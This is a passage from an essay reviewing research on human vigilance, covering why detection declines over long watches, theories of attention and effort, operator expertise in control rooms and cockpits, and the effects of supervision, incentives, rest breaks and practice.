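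They cited the 50-minute watch as a reason for building the task this way. If people quickly automate the detection of a signal, an ordinary watching task won't reveal their lapses, so the SART makes them automate their response to the non-signals instead. The two research programmes are therefore more compatible than they first appear. A habit of responding to the signal protects an observer from lapses, but hours of uneventful watching mainly train the habit of treating everything as a non-signal, which makes lapses more likely.

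There is little evidence, though, that mindlessness explains the vigilance decrement. Robertson's team found no effect of time on the task, which lasted under five minutes, and suggested that lapses come and go over a few seconds. The faster presses could also have caused the errors by leaving less time to stop, and the researchers conceded that the timing evidence alone couldn't settle the matter.

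The strongest evidence against the mindlessness account is the experiment by Grier and colleagues, in which observers on both kinds of task reported high workload and stress. The same paper cites a 1994 study by Grubb and colleagues, who gave an ordinary vigilance task to people who described themselves as absent-minded and to people who did not. The absent-minded observers performed just as well but rated the task as more demanding. This fits poorly with the mindlessness account and is somewhat encouraging for training, since it suggests that people prone to drifting can make up for it with effort.

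### Failing control of attention

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) later proposed a cause for this drift in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. Their account is that executive control, the ability to direct attentional resources towards a goal, declines during a watch, while the resources themselves don't shrink. Because the mind wanders by default, a growing share of attention goes to unrelated thoughts, until the task gets less than it needs and people detect fewer signals.

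This explains why people's minds wander more during easy tasks, when they can let their attention drift without doing much worse. Seli (2018) found that people also adjust their mind wandering to the demands they expect from a task. The account also fits results that are difficult to explain with rival theories. Fortenbaugh, DeGutis and Esterman (2017), in *Recent theoretical, neural, and clinical advances in sustained attention research*, point out that making a task more engaging sometimes improves performance even though it also makes the task more demanding, which is hard to explain if performance declines because a supply runs out. It is also hard to explain why watching feels so effortful with a theory based only on mind wandering.

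The most direct recent evidence comes from Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*. They gave 310 students a ten-minute online SART and interrupted them 15 times to ask where their attention had just been, from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task). Over the three blocks, accuracy scores fell by about 7 percent, reaction times became more erratic, and reported mind wandering rose. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to show larger declines in performance, with a correlation of −0.48 for accuracy and 0.38 for reaction time variability. An earlier 20-minute study of military personnel also found a strong link.

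I would not rely on the −0.48. The paper's table of estimates gives a negative variance for the students' accuracy slopes, which is impossible, and the correlation comes out at −0.48 only if one ignores the variance's minus sign. With just five 3s in each block, accuracy may have been too noisy to estimate each student's slope. The 0.38 doesn't have this problem, but average mind wandering rose only from 1.4 to 1.8, so most students still reported being largely on task at the end. A correlation between two declines also doesn't establish which caused the other. Loss of interest might have made students both drift and become erratic, and those who reported more motivation and interest did show smaller rises in both. Their accuracy, however, fell about as fast as everyone else's.

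Researchers have much less often tested the central claim, that control fails over time. Hemmerich and colleagues report one study that found no decline in executive control during the task, and another that found a small correlation between a decline in control and a decline in detections. They also consider the explanation of why control weakens rather abstract.

Smallwood and Schooler (2015) argue that regulating mind wandering relies on executive control, and that its effects depend partly on whether people are aware of their own thoughts. If this is right, people who learned to notice their drift sooner would have shorter lapses, whatever display they were monitoring. The benefit would be smallest at the start of a watch, when there is little drift to correct, and would grow as the watch went on. This training would do less for people who let their minds wander on purpose, because they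 already know they are doing it. Fortenbaugh and colleagues describe studies in which intentional mind wandering was more closely related than unintentional mind wandering to low motivation and a larger vigilance decrement.

### Effort that goes elsewhere

Boredom of this kind is central to *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013). Executive functions can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them for one task means giving up the next-best use. On this account, people experience that cost as a feeling of effort, which leads them to put less into the current task. An hour into a watch, they put in less because thinking about almost anything else has become relatively more attractive, not because a mental resource has run out.

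Experiments that vary incentives support this view. In a study reviewed by Fortenbaugh's team, Hopstaken and colleagues had people do a demanding memory task for two hours. Accuracy fell, and people's pupils widened less in response to each item, a sign of lower engagement. When the experimenters then announced that doing well would shorten the rest of the session, both measures returned to their early levels. Michael Esterman and colleagues found that the usual small payments for each response raised accuracy throughout a task without changing how fast it declined, while a single $18 prize awarded at the end of a ten-minute run removed the decline.

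Someone who thinks attention draws on a limited resource can reply that people keep a reserve for when it matters. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one such proposal, in which brain cells use stored glycogen for short bursts of work when the reward justifies it, though they think it needs much more testing. A reserve would explain a brief recovery better than it would explain the absence of any decline, but ten minutes is too short to tell whether the $18 prize prevented the decline or postponed it.

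The opportunity-cost account is less encouraging about training than the resource-control account. Practice in noticing drift would help people who want to return to the task, but it would not make the task more worthwhile. Practice that makes detection automatic might do better, because it frees the executive functions for other uses and so removes most of the opportunity cost of keeping watch.

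None of these theories makes quantitative predictions. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises resource depletion as "at best a qualitative and vague model", and the same criticism applies to its competitors. Thomson and his colleagues don't specify how fast control fails, and Kurzban's team doesn't specify how fast the alternatives gain in value. So if a training study finds that the slope has flattened by, say, a quarter, none of these theories would have predicted that figure.

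### Judgements that cost less

In the remaining mechanism, training makes a signal easier to tell from a non-signal, so each judgement uses less capacity and leaves more for keeping up the watch. This could help people even if they don't become better at staying alert. It fits resource theory well, since Helton and Russell expect the decline to be larger when a task puts a heavier load on memory, and practice can lighten that load. For example, an inspector who has to recall the correct gap between two dots before judging each part does more work than one who can see at once that a gap is wrong.

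Simple arithmetic shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that an observer has a store of S units of capacity, that each judgement uses k units, that e items arrive each minute, and that the observer recovers r units a minute. If the observer uses capacity faster than it recovers, the store lasts for

$$T = \frac{S}{e\,k - r}\ \text{minutes}$$

With invented values of S = 100 and r = 15, the store lasts as follows.

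| Units used per judgement | 20 items a minute | 40 items a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (untrained) | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.8 | 100 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.7 | never runs out | 8 minutes |

At the slower rate, training that cuts the effort per judgement by a fifth makes the store last five times as long, and a slightly larger cut removes the decline altogether. At 40 items a minute, the same one-fifth cut makes the store last only a few minutes longer. The size of the store and the speed of recovery are the same in every row. Even if attention is a limited resource, training could therefore help a lot, at least on tasks that use capacity only slightly faster than it recovers. The real relationship is surely messier, but any version of resource theory in which easier judgements use less capacity will give roughly this pattern.

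The same training should help if Thomson and his colleagues are right. They argue that performance suffers once the attention left for a task drops below what the task needs, so training that reduces this need should delay the decline.

Hemmerich and colleagues report larger decrements when signals are harder to see, which supports the idea. But they also report studies in which people did worse on less demanding tasks, and one in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though other researchers have not always reproduced this effect. If too little demand is itself a problem, an observer who finds every judgement easy may be more bored and may stop looking at the screen, in which case easier perception would not help.

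### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

The mechanisms predict different patterns of results, provided that a study measures more than the average score on the trained task.

| What training changes | Level at the start | Slope | Where the gain carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection of the trained signals | Higher | Nearly flat for sensitivity; hits may still fall | The same signals, or others of the same category |
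| Control of attention | About the same | Flatter | Many tasks, including ones with different signals or senses |
| Cheaper perception | Higher | Flatter, mostly where judgements were demanding | Tasks that need the same kind of discrimination |

The most informative test is to change the task after training. For example, experimenters could train people to find one slightly longer line among others, then ask them to listen for a slightly louder tone. If they did better than untrained people, that would suggest they had gained better control of attention and not just skill at judging lines. If the experimenters instead kept the lines but made the former signals non-signals, people who had learned to detect those signals automatically should do worse than beginners, because their attention would keep going to the wrong lines.

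Giving observers a second task during the watch shows whether their detection has become automatic or has only improved in the ordinary way. Schneider's participants reached their best accuracy on a digit search after about two sessions when they gave it their full attention, but kept improving for eight sessions when it was the secondary task. Two observers with the same score on a test without a second task can therefore need quite different amounts of attention to reach it.

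Varying the strength of the signals also helps distinguish better control from better perception. Better control should reduce misses of even the most obvious signals, because those misses come from lapses, while better perception should mostly improve detection of faint ones. This matters because a gain on two different computer tasks isn't enough to establish better control. People could have learned to press more slowly or say yes more readily, and either habit could carry over between tasks without making them more alert.

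## The case that knowledge of the domain matters more than alertness

A laboratory vigilance task usually has one display and one kind of signal, so an observer can do little except stay alert. A control room or flight deck shows more information than anyone can take in, so operators have to choose what to look at. Some researchers therefore think that good operators succeed mainly because they know what to look for, when and where, and less because of their general alertness.

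Suppose a panel has 60 indicators, checking one takes two seconds, and a fault shows on a single indicator for 30 seconds. A novice who checks all 60 needs two minutes per round and so catches only a quarter of the faults, even with perfect attention. An experienced colleague knows that 90 percent of faults appear on ten of the indicators and checks only those. A round takes 20 seconds, so the colleague can see every fault that appears on those ten. The table also shows what happens if each of them lapses on three checks in every sixteen.

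| Observer | Faults on the ten usual indicators | Faults on the other fifty | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, no lapses | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Novice, with lapses | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Colleague, no lapses | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Colleague, with lapses | 89% | 0% | 80% |

In an invented example, a novice detects 20 percent of faults. Eliminating the novice's lapses in attention would raise this to 25 percent, while teaching the novice where to look would raise it to 80 percent, even with the lapses. The example favours the argument because it assumes that there is too much to check and that faults are more common in particular places.

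### Four things that expertise can mean

Part of expertise is knowing how the system behaves. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators. The researchers had defined a mental model as a person's understanding of how something works, and after the study they added how the system fails and what workarounds exist. Much of this knowledge can come from books, briefings and colleagues.

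Practised perception differs from factual knowledge because it comes from looking at many examples. A radiologist may know exactly what a hairline fracture is and still need to look at hundreds of X-rays before being able to spot such fractures quickly.

Experts also have more accurate expectations of how often and where signals occur, but these expectations don't always help detection. National Academies Press cites several studies in which people who first practised with frequent signals later did better than people who first practised with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the later test. Overestimating how common signals are can therefore improve detection, probably because it makes people more willing to report them. An expert who correctly expects very few signals may miss more of them.

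Finally, selection could explain why veterans outperform beginners. People who are bad at watching a screen, or who hate it, tend to leave the job, so those who remain could do better without having learned anything. No training course could then reproduce their advantage. A study that compares veterans with beginners at one point in time can't easily rule out selection.

### Cue utilisation

Mark Wiggins and colleagues give a more specific account of what experience adds. They define a cue as a learned link between a feature of a situation and the event that tends to go with it, and cue utilisation as how readily a person uses such links.

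A new controller who sees the voltage drop at one point on a power network has to remember that reading, find the neighbouring ones, recall what each should be and work out a cause. An experienced controller recognises a likely cause from the same readings straight away, and so has one thing to hold in mind instead of four or five. If a heavier memory load does steepen the decline in performance, as Helton and Russell expect, cue utilisation could explain how expertise might slow that decline as well as raise performance overall.

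Wiggins's group measures cue utilisation with short tests, such as finding the important feature in a familiar scene as fast as possible. Operators who do similar work get different scores, which makes the measure more informative than years of service. But a high score might also reflect general quickness or an interest in the job, so a correlation between cue utilisation and steady attention would not show that teaching people cues makes their attention steadier.

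Schneider's trainees improved only when the same stimulus consistently counted as a signal. A cue that often points to the wrong event should be similarly hard to learn, and real control rooms have many such cues.

### How operators monitor a nuclear plant

Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns investigated how operators cope with this. Their field study, *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), covers two Canadian plants during normal operation. Roth writes in *Finishing the Interface Design*, a summary of the project, that researchers commonly assumed these quiet periods resemble a vigilance task. One plant had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other had slightly more computer displays. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), a conference paper apparently on the same fieldwork, reports that the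 team observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours.

In a classic vigil, the observer looks for a faint abnormality against a quiet background. The control room operators instead watched displays that changed all the time, and they had to pick out the few changes worth pursuing. *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005) describes the causes. A control room had hundreds of indicators, and operators could monitor thousands of parameters. Some component or instrument was always missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair, so it was hard to know what a normal reading looked like. The alarms did not depend on context, so the same one might sound for a faulty component and for one that a crew was repairing. The instruments were so close together that operators had trouble reading them from a distance.

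Operators therefore needed to know what was going on in the plant before they could make much sense of a reading. They learned this by talking to colleagues at shift changes and to staff out in the plant, reading the logs, and walking around the plant themselves. An operator who knows that a crew is working on a pump can disregard its alarm, while an equally alert operator who doesn't know has to investigate.

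Operators also adapted the control room to their needs, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They removed or reduced meaningless changes and made important information stand out. They created indicators and alarms that the designers had not intended, and left themselves reminders. For example, an operator waiting for a tank to fill could set an alarm just below the target level instead of having to remember to check it. The researchers concluded that monitoring is better described as problem-solving than as vigilance, in normal operation as well as in emergencies.

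The study is good evidence of which strategies skilled operators use, and the similarity between two differently equipped plants makes it more convincing. It is weak evidence that the strategies work, because observers in a working control room don't know which signals everybody missed. They therefore can't compare the misses of operators who use many strategies with those of operators who use few.

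The strategies also differ in how far they replace alertness. An alarm will sound even if the operator who set it has stopped paying attention. But operators must be attentive to decide which reading to check next and to notice that it doesn't fit with the last one. Some of the benefit of expertise might therefore fade during a long shift, as performance does in other effortful work.

### Expectations on the flight deck

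Two decades later, Mumaw reached a similar view of airline pilots in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), which describes monitoring as sense-making. A skilled pilot typically has an expected value in mind before glancing at an instrument. If the reading is very different, the pilot is surprised and looks for an explanation. Pilots also monitor things that no display shows, such as whether the aircraft will slow down in time for a stable approach. A pilot who can't make that projection has nothing to compare the speed reading with.

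Eye-tracking studies have found a few recognisable patterns in how pilots look at the main instruments during manual approaches, but none across the whole flight deck. Some studies find differences between skilled and less skilled pilots, though Mumaw and his co-authors don't think these amount to a description of expertise. This fits the idea that good monitoring depends more on interpretation than on a habit of looking in the right order. The support is indirect, because eye-tracking might be too crude to pick up a real difference in how experts look.

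### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

In 1987 Robert Mackie, who worked on sonar watchkeeping, doubted that vigilance research was ready to recommend countermeasures, because laboratory tasks were so unlike the jobs they were supposed to represent. Researchers typically gave simple, artificial signals to observers with little practice and no stake in the result. The students in Grier's experiment practised for eight minutes before judging imaginary electronics parts. If the decline depends on these conditions, trained operators may not experience it, and so may not need a remedy that works in the laboratory.

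Artificial laboratory tasks can also make vigilance look easier to sustain than it is in real work. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, point out that real sonar targets are very rare and that operators usually get no feedback on their performance. Both conditions make it harder to stay vigilant. Mackie had doubts about laboratory tasks, but he evidently didn't think experienced operators were safe from losing vigilance.

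Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) argues, more radically, that the decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm that treatment causes. In his view, experimenters and employers force people to watch badly designed displays, and the people adapt sensibly to a poor situation. What looks like failing capacity is, he argues, an "invigilant" response that grows as the watch goes on. He holds designers responsible and thinks that well-designed work should not require enforced monitoring at all. Sharpe and Tyndall give similar advice but start from the opposite premise.

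Hancock's argument weakens the laboratory evidence against trained operators, but it does little to support the idea that knowledge protects them. An expert who must watch a bad display has as much reason to reduce their effort as a novice, and perhaps more if they know that nothing is likely to happen. Hancock's later article, *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, is more balanced and treats the decrement as evidence of both imposed conditions and limited capacity.

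Making a laboratory task more like a job doesn't reliably remove the decline either. Adams's complicated displays produced little decline, but when Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal onwards, according to National Academies Press. Martin Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low level, beyond which performance got worse and the decline returned. Real jobs are more complex than Mackworth's clock, but it's hard to predict from this whether their decline will be larger or smaller.

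### Does an expert's advantage carry over?

If experience made people better at paying attention in general, experts should also do well outside their own field. Beck, Martin and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Eyes-On Training and Radiological Expertise* with people who read X-rays of animals. In their first experiment, 41 undergraduates and 80 veterinary students looked at an image for four seconds, saw a blank screen for 0.8 seconds, then looked at the same image or a slightly changed one and said whether anything had changed. Half the trials used X-rays, in which a fracture might have healed, and half used ordinary photographs, in which a shoe might have disappeared.

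Only the students who had completed a four-week radiology rotation did better on X-rays than on photographs. During the rotation they spent their days reading X-rays, checking their answers against a key and going through cases with a radiologist. They scored 0.60 on X-rays and 0.54 on photographs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Beck and her co-authors concluded that classroom knowledge doesn't help until students apply it to real images. This is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support, because veterinary students who had not yet taken any radiology classes scored 0.59 on the X-rays.

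The second experiment is more convincing. An original image alternated with a changed version several times a second, and participants clicked on the difference as soon as they found it.

| Group | Changes found in X-rays | Time | Changes found in photographs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 veterinary faculty | 96% | 6.4 s | 94% | 8.2 s |
| 18 faculty from other fields | 79% | 11.1 s | 93% | 8.3 s |
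| 24 undergraduates | 74% | 9.4 s | 90% | 6.5 s |

The vets were much better on X-rays but no better on photographs. This is also some evidence against selection, because if the profession attracted or kept people with unusually good visual memory, the vets should have done better on both. They could still have been selected for a talent specific to X-rays.

Among the vets, neither more years in practice nor more hours per week spent on X-rays was associated with better performance. Beck and her co-authors infer that the benefit of experience comes in the first few years and then levels off. With 19 people, though, a correlation had to be about 0.46 or more to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit of longer experience.

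Other studies in the review mostly support the view that expertise stays within its field. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd. But they did better than novices at detecting faint dots in images that were not X-rays, and people who trained on action video games for 30 hours improved on unrelated attention tasks. Sensitivity to faint contrasts may carry over to other faint images in a way that knowledge of bones does not.

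Beck's trials lasted from seconds to three minutes, so the results concern the level of performance. Finding out whether the vets' advantage lasts, grows or shrinks would take a long watch.

### Experience without immunity

The wartime radar crews were well trained, but their detections still fell. Although Mumaw and his co-authors put great weight on pilots' knowledge, they also list vigilance failures among the barriers to good monitoring. They think attention sometimes deteriorates considerably after as little as 15 minutes, and that urging pilots to stay vigilant won't solve the problem.

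Practice on a realistic task doesn't necessarily remove the decline either. Colquhoun (1977), in *Simultaneous Monitoring of a Number of Auditory Sonar Outputs*, studied watchkeepers over 11 days, and the declines within sessions persisted throughout. Eleven days is short compared with a career, so this is better evidence against brief practice as a remedy than against expertise.

Knowing where to look also isn't enough if the mind is busy with something else. *Vigilance impossible* cites research in which people who were talking or listening failed to take in what they were looking directly at. In the invented panel, lapses lowered the experienced colleague's score by ten points and the novice's by only five, because the colleague had more detections to lose. Expertise can thus make alertness more valuable. The most defensible claim is that knowledge greatly improves performance and probably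 slows its decline where it makes judgements easier, but still leaves people vulnerable to drift and fatigue.

### Blind spots

Another problem in the panel example is that the colleague misses every fault on the 50 indicators they ignore, while the novice catches some. Su and Yurcik warn that air traffic controllers may miss unexpected events because of their expectations, and Mumaw et al. say that pilots can fail to see unexpected values on the displays in front of them.

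It is less clear that experts are worse than novices at noticing the unexpected. Beck and her co-authors describe a study in which football experts were quicker than novices to notice a ball that had been added to a scene, but no better or worse at noticing that the referee's glove had changed colour. Experts are more likely to be at a disadvantage when their knowledge changes where they look, because the unexpected event may then never come into view.

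Experts could occasionally check the unlikely places, but this can reduce the total number of faults they detect. Suppose the colleague adds five of the other 50 indicators to every round, which now takes 30 seconds. With the same rate of lapses, detections on the usual ten fall from 89 percent to 81, and detections elsewhere rise from zero to 8. Since only one fault in ten occurs elsewhere, total detections drop from 80 percent to 74. The extra checks are worthwhile only if an unusual fault does more than about eight times as much harm as a usual one. That may well be true in a nuclear plant, but an operator who has seen only the usual faults has little basis for judging it.

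## Whether instructions, rewards and short breaks improve detection

Building expertise takes years, but an employer can give an operator instructions, offer a bonus or schedule a rest the same day. None of these teaches a skill, so if one of them improves detection, the operator was already capable of doing better. Psychologists have therefore also used them to test theories of why detection declines over time.

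### Mackworth's telephone call

In one version of the clock test, Mackworth kept observers at the clock for two hours without a rest or any change to the display, and telephoned them after the first hour to ask them to do even better for the rest of the session. According to Broadbent's *Perception and Communication* (1957), they returned to full efficiency after the call, but the improvement died away after another half-hour.

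Observers also do well for about the first half-hour of an ordinary watch, so the call seems to have returned them to their starting level without changing how they declined from there. The invented observers who detect 80, 70, 66 and 65 percent of signals in successive half-hours average about 70 percent over the whole watch. If a call after an hour returned them to their starting level, they would detect 80 and 70 percent in the second hour, and their average would rise to 75 percent.

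The real gain from the message was probably smaller than it appeared. Shalev reports that having to listen for the telephone while watching lowered observers' performance overall, although detections rose sharply once the message came. Some of that rise may have come from relief at no longer having to listen. Observers may also have adopted a looser criterion, since someone who has just heard a plea for better results has a reason to press when in doubt. They received only one call, so the result doesn't show whether a second or third would work as well.

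### Telling people that the watch matters

Mackworth's other appeals failed. He gave some observers a second display that supposedly showed an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour, and told them beforehand to be especially alert then and to expect more signals. Their performance declined like everyone else's. Dummy tablets didn't help either, though benzedrine, an amphetamine, kept performance steady for the whole session. Shalev concludes that making people more aware of a task's aims doesn't prevent the decline. The telephone call may have succeeded where the briefing failed because it came when observers were flagging and from a person who evidently cared how they were doing.

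Describing the job as interesting did little better. In *Instruction effects on watch keeping in a "simple" vigilance task* (1971), the experimenters told one group to expect a challenging task and another to expect a monotonous one. Detections fell over time in both experiments, and in the second the two groups detected the same share of signals. The people who expected monotony made fewer and fewer false alarms, so the instruction may have affected how readily they responded.

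### Being watched

D. C. Fraser discovered the effect of an audience by accident. While using the clock test to study the angle of the display, he found that his observers did not show the usual decline after half an hour. He had been in the room with them, whereas Mackworth's observers had worked alone. He then compared the two conditions directly, using a task in which people reported the occasional circle of unusual size. Broadbent reports that Fraser's presence sharply improved performance.

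Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, tested the effect of a more intimidating audience. They ran 14 experiments for the US Army with about 600 National Guard trainees, most of whom sat alone in soundproof booths. Twenty red lamps around a dial lit up in turn, and the signal to detect was a lamp that failed to light.

In the supervision experiment, signals came 12 times an hour for 135 minutes. Half the trainees knew that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would look in from time to time, and each of them received about four visits. The visitor entered when no signal was due, stayed until at least one had appeared, and pointed out any misses. The experimenters told the other trainees that detecting as many signals as possible was important for the research, but left them unsupervised.

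The supervised trainees did much better throughout, and by the end their lead was wider than the one that rest breaks produced in another of the experiments. Supervision clearly raised overall performance, but it is less certain that it slowed the decline. Both groups declined between the first and second periods, and only the unsupervised group fell further in the third. The test for a difference between the two declines gave an F of 2.16, where about 2.45 would be significant at the 5 percent level. Bergum and Lehr describe 20 trainees per group, but their statistical table fits a total of 30, so the test had little power. The experiment also provides evidence about appeals to importance, because the unsupervised group had heard only an appeal and did badly.

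The reason supervision worked is less clear. The visitors told trainees about their misses, and this feedback alone may have helped. They don't seem to have commented on false alarms, and Bergum and Lehr scored only correct detections and response times, so the supervised trainees may just have learned to press more readily.

Later studies suggest that the threat of being judged matters more than having someone present. National Academies Press describes a 1969 experiment by Klinger in which a co-worker's presence helped only if the co-worker could see how well the observer was doing. *Facilitating Sustained Attention* reports that, in a 24-minute watch with 132 observers, an evaluating onlooker reduced false alarms, while mere presence produced no significant improvement. *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2017) found that a supervisor reduced false alarms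 and shortened response times.

These recent gains are also in the overall level of performance, but they came from fewer false alarms, whereas the Army's came from more detections. One possible reason is that people guard against whichever error they think the supervisor will notice. If so, a supervisor who complains only about misses would get more false alarms, and vice versa.

### Small payments and one large one

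Bergum and Lehr also promised 20 trainees 20 cents for every signal they detected, minus 20 cents for every miss, so a perfect hour earned $2.40. The paid group did better than an unpaid group for the first 20 minutes but no better for the remaining 40. Everyone then rested and did another 90 minutes without pay. The previously paid group started level with the others, then did worse than them for the last hour. On this evidence, payment made the decline steeper, and removing it worsened later performance.

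Michael Esterman's group in Boston got a more favourable result in 2014 with a much shorter task. Participants watched photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another every 0.8 seconds. They pressed a key for each city and held back for each mountain, and one scene in ten was a mountain. One group had no incentive, a second could shorten the task by doing well, a third earned money for accuracy, and a fourth earned money and occasionally saw a running total. All three incentives made people more accurate and their response times steadier, but performance fell equally fast in all four groups over the ten minutes. Trach (2025) lists two later replications of the overall improvement. These findings may not conflict with the Army result, since Esterman's task was shorter than the 20 minutes for which the trainees' bonus worked.

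The unchanged slope seems to support resource theory, because paying people appears to make them try harder without slowing their decline. But the opportunity-cost model can also explain it. When people earn a little for each response, the amount they can still earn shrinks as the task goes on. If $18 is available over ten minutes, only about $3.60 remains after eight. In that model, participants weigh the task against alternatives such as daydreaming, so they have less and less reason to stay with it.

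In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these explanations by keeping the stake constant. Participants again began with $18. In one version they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other they lost the whole $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, marked by a green outline when it appeared. The experimenters told them this mountain would appear at a random moment, but it always appeared after ten minutes, and the analysis covered only the ten minutes before it. Resource theory predicts a decline in both versions, while the opportunity-cost model predicts a smaller decline when the full $18 is always at stake.

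Each participant did two runs, with about 20 minutes of questionnaires between them. The table gives the average change in d' per minute.

| Group | First run | Change per minute | Second run | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (18 people) | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 1b (17 people) | One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 2 (18 people) | No money | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
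| 3 (18 people) | One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

A decline of 0.08 per minute is large, adding up to about 0.8 over ten minutes. The decline disappeared in all three groups that faced the single large loss on their second run. Practice alone can't explain this, since group 1b still declined on its second run, when the losses were small.

On a first run, the large loss prevented decline much less reliably. Group 1b declined as fast as people with no money at stake, while group 3 showed no significant decline. The two groups' average decline was about 0.07 per minute, roughly the same as with small losses. Esterman and colleagues suggest that a new task puts a heavier load on working memory, which may drain resources however motivated a person is, and that ten minutes of experience lightens that load. Money and practice may therefore work only in combination. If so, the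 result would be more relevant to experienced operators than to the novices who usually take part in vigilance experiments, but a security screener's shift lasts far longer than ten minutes.

The stake may not have been as constant as the design intended. People who expect a costly mountain at a random moment may think it more likely to come next the longer they wait. The incentive would then grow during the run, which could hide a decline that would show under a constant incentive. The task is also closer to the SART than to Mackworth's clock, since people press almost continuously.

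### Recovery after two hours

In *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement*, Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues (2015) gave people far longer to tire, using a two-hour memory experiment. Performance recovered once people could shorten the rest of the session by doing well. The P3, a brain wave that follows an item by about a third of a second and is larger when people attend to that item, followed the same course.

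A companion paper, *The window of my eyes* (2015), found that only the pupil's response to each item shrank, not its resting size.

A promise provides no rest, so it could not have restored performance if a long watch had simply used up people's capacity to detect signals. Hopstaken's participants and Mackworth's observers must both have had some unused capacity. Their recovery is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of depletion, in which people detect fewer signals because they have nothing left. It is weaker evidence against the proposal that the brain keeps a reserve for important moments. That proposal predicts that the recovery will be brief and that a second appeal will do less than the first, but an experiment with one appeal can't test either prediction.

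Other evidence suggests that motivation explains only some of the changes that come with a long task. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, money improved accuracy and speed only once people's vigilance had fallen. It also brought the P3 (which the paper calls the P300) back to its earlier size, but the wave still arrived late with or without the money.

The recovery is also unreliable. In his doctoral dissertation, Robison (2018) offered some participants money and others early release from the experiment. Neither incentive changed performance, although participants offered early release reported more motivation, more alertness and less mind wandering. This result is hard to reconcile with theories in which motivation alone sustains performance, and it suggests that self-reports are a poor way to judge incentives. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and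 Smilek, 2026) still describes the cause of the decrement as a central open question.

How long the effect lasts may matter more to a supervisor than its cause. If a reminder works for half an hour, a two-hour watch needs at least three of them, and each one may distract the operator and be easier to ignore than the last. Knowing when the watch will end doesn't solve the problem either. Bergum and Lehr let 20 trainees keep their wristwatches on and told them exactly how long they would be in the booth. Their detections rose by 18 percent between the last two periods, but only because they had fallen well below the other group in the middle of the watch, and the rise just brought them level.

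### Short breaks

Short breaks have a better record than instructions and rewards. When two men took alternate half-hours at Mackworth's clock, performance stayed roughly constant. Bergum and Lehr gave 20 trainees a ten-minute rest outside the booth after each half-hour of a 90-minute watch. Their detections also stayed almost constant, while detections by trainees who worked without a break dropped markedly. The result was the same with 24 signals an hour and with six. Rest reduced the decline during the watch as well as raising overall detection. It may not have eliminated the decline, because when the researchers later tested various combinations of rest, supervision and working in pairs, a small decline remained in every one.

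Resource theory easily explains why rest helps, but Ariga and Lleras (2011) claimed that people don't need rest, only to stop thinking about the task for a moment. They proposed that the mind gets used to an unchanging goal, much as people stop noticing the feel of their clothes, and that briefly dropping the goal reverses this. Their observers held digits in memory during a visual watch. Detection declined steeply among those who recalled the digits only at the end, but did not decline among those who also recalled them now and then during the watch.

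This result would be a serious problem for resource theory, since the second group did more mental work and sustained its performance better. Based on this result, Lleras told the Illinois News Bureau that people should take brief breaks during long tasks.

Later experiments have not supported the claim. One team used a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, and found substantial evidence that such interruptions made no difference. In another experiment, switching between goals did not change the linear decline in performance, while rest breaks reduced the effort and time pressure that people reported. Both teams took their results as support for resource theory. Other researchers have since found that short breaks can help to sustain performance without stopping the mind from wandering, so their benefit doesn't seem to depend on preventing distraction.

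Disagreements of this kind are hard to settle with classic vigilance tasks. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* notes that these tasks record few responses in a given time, so they measure attention less reliably than fast, continuous tests. Still, the original finding was no decline at all, and an effect that large should have reappeared if it were general.

Bergum and Lehr thought that pauses shorter than ten minutes might work equally well, but they did not test any. Taking a pause may matter more than what people do during it. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments that found no evidence that looking at pictures of nature restored performance more than control conditions did.

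## Whether practice with feedback slows the decline and transfers to other tasks

Rest restores an operator's performance but doesn't improve their skill at monitoring, which practice might do. Psychologists have tested amounts of practice ranging from one extra session to twenty.

### Repeating the same watch

Smith, Helton and colleagues (2021), in *Performance, Hemodynamics, and Stress in a Two-Day Vigilance Task*, had people do the same vigilance task on two occasions and measured the speed of blood flow in the brain. As usual in such tasks, performance and blood flow speed fell during both sessions, and people reported high workload and stress. People did better overall in the second session, but their performance still declined as the session went on.

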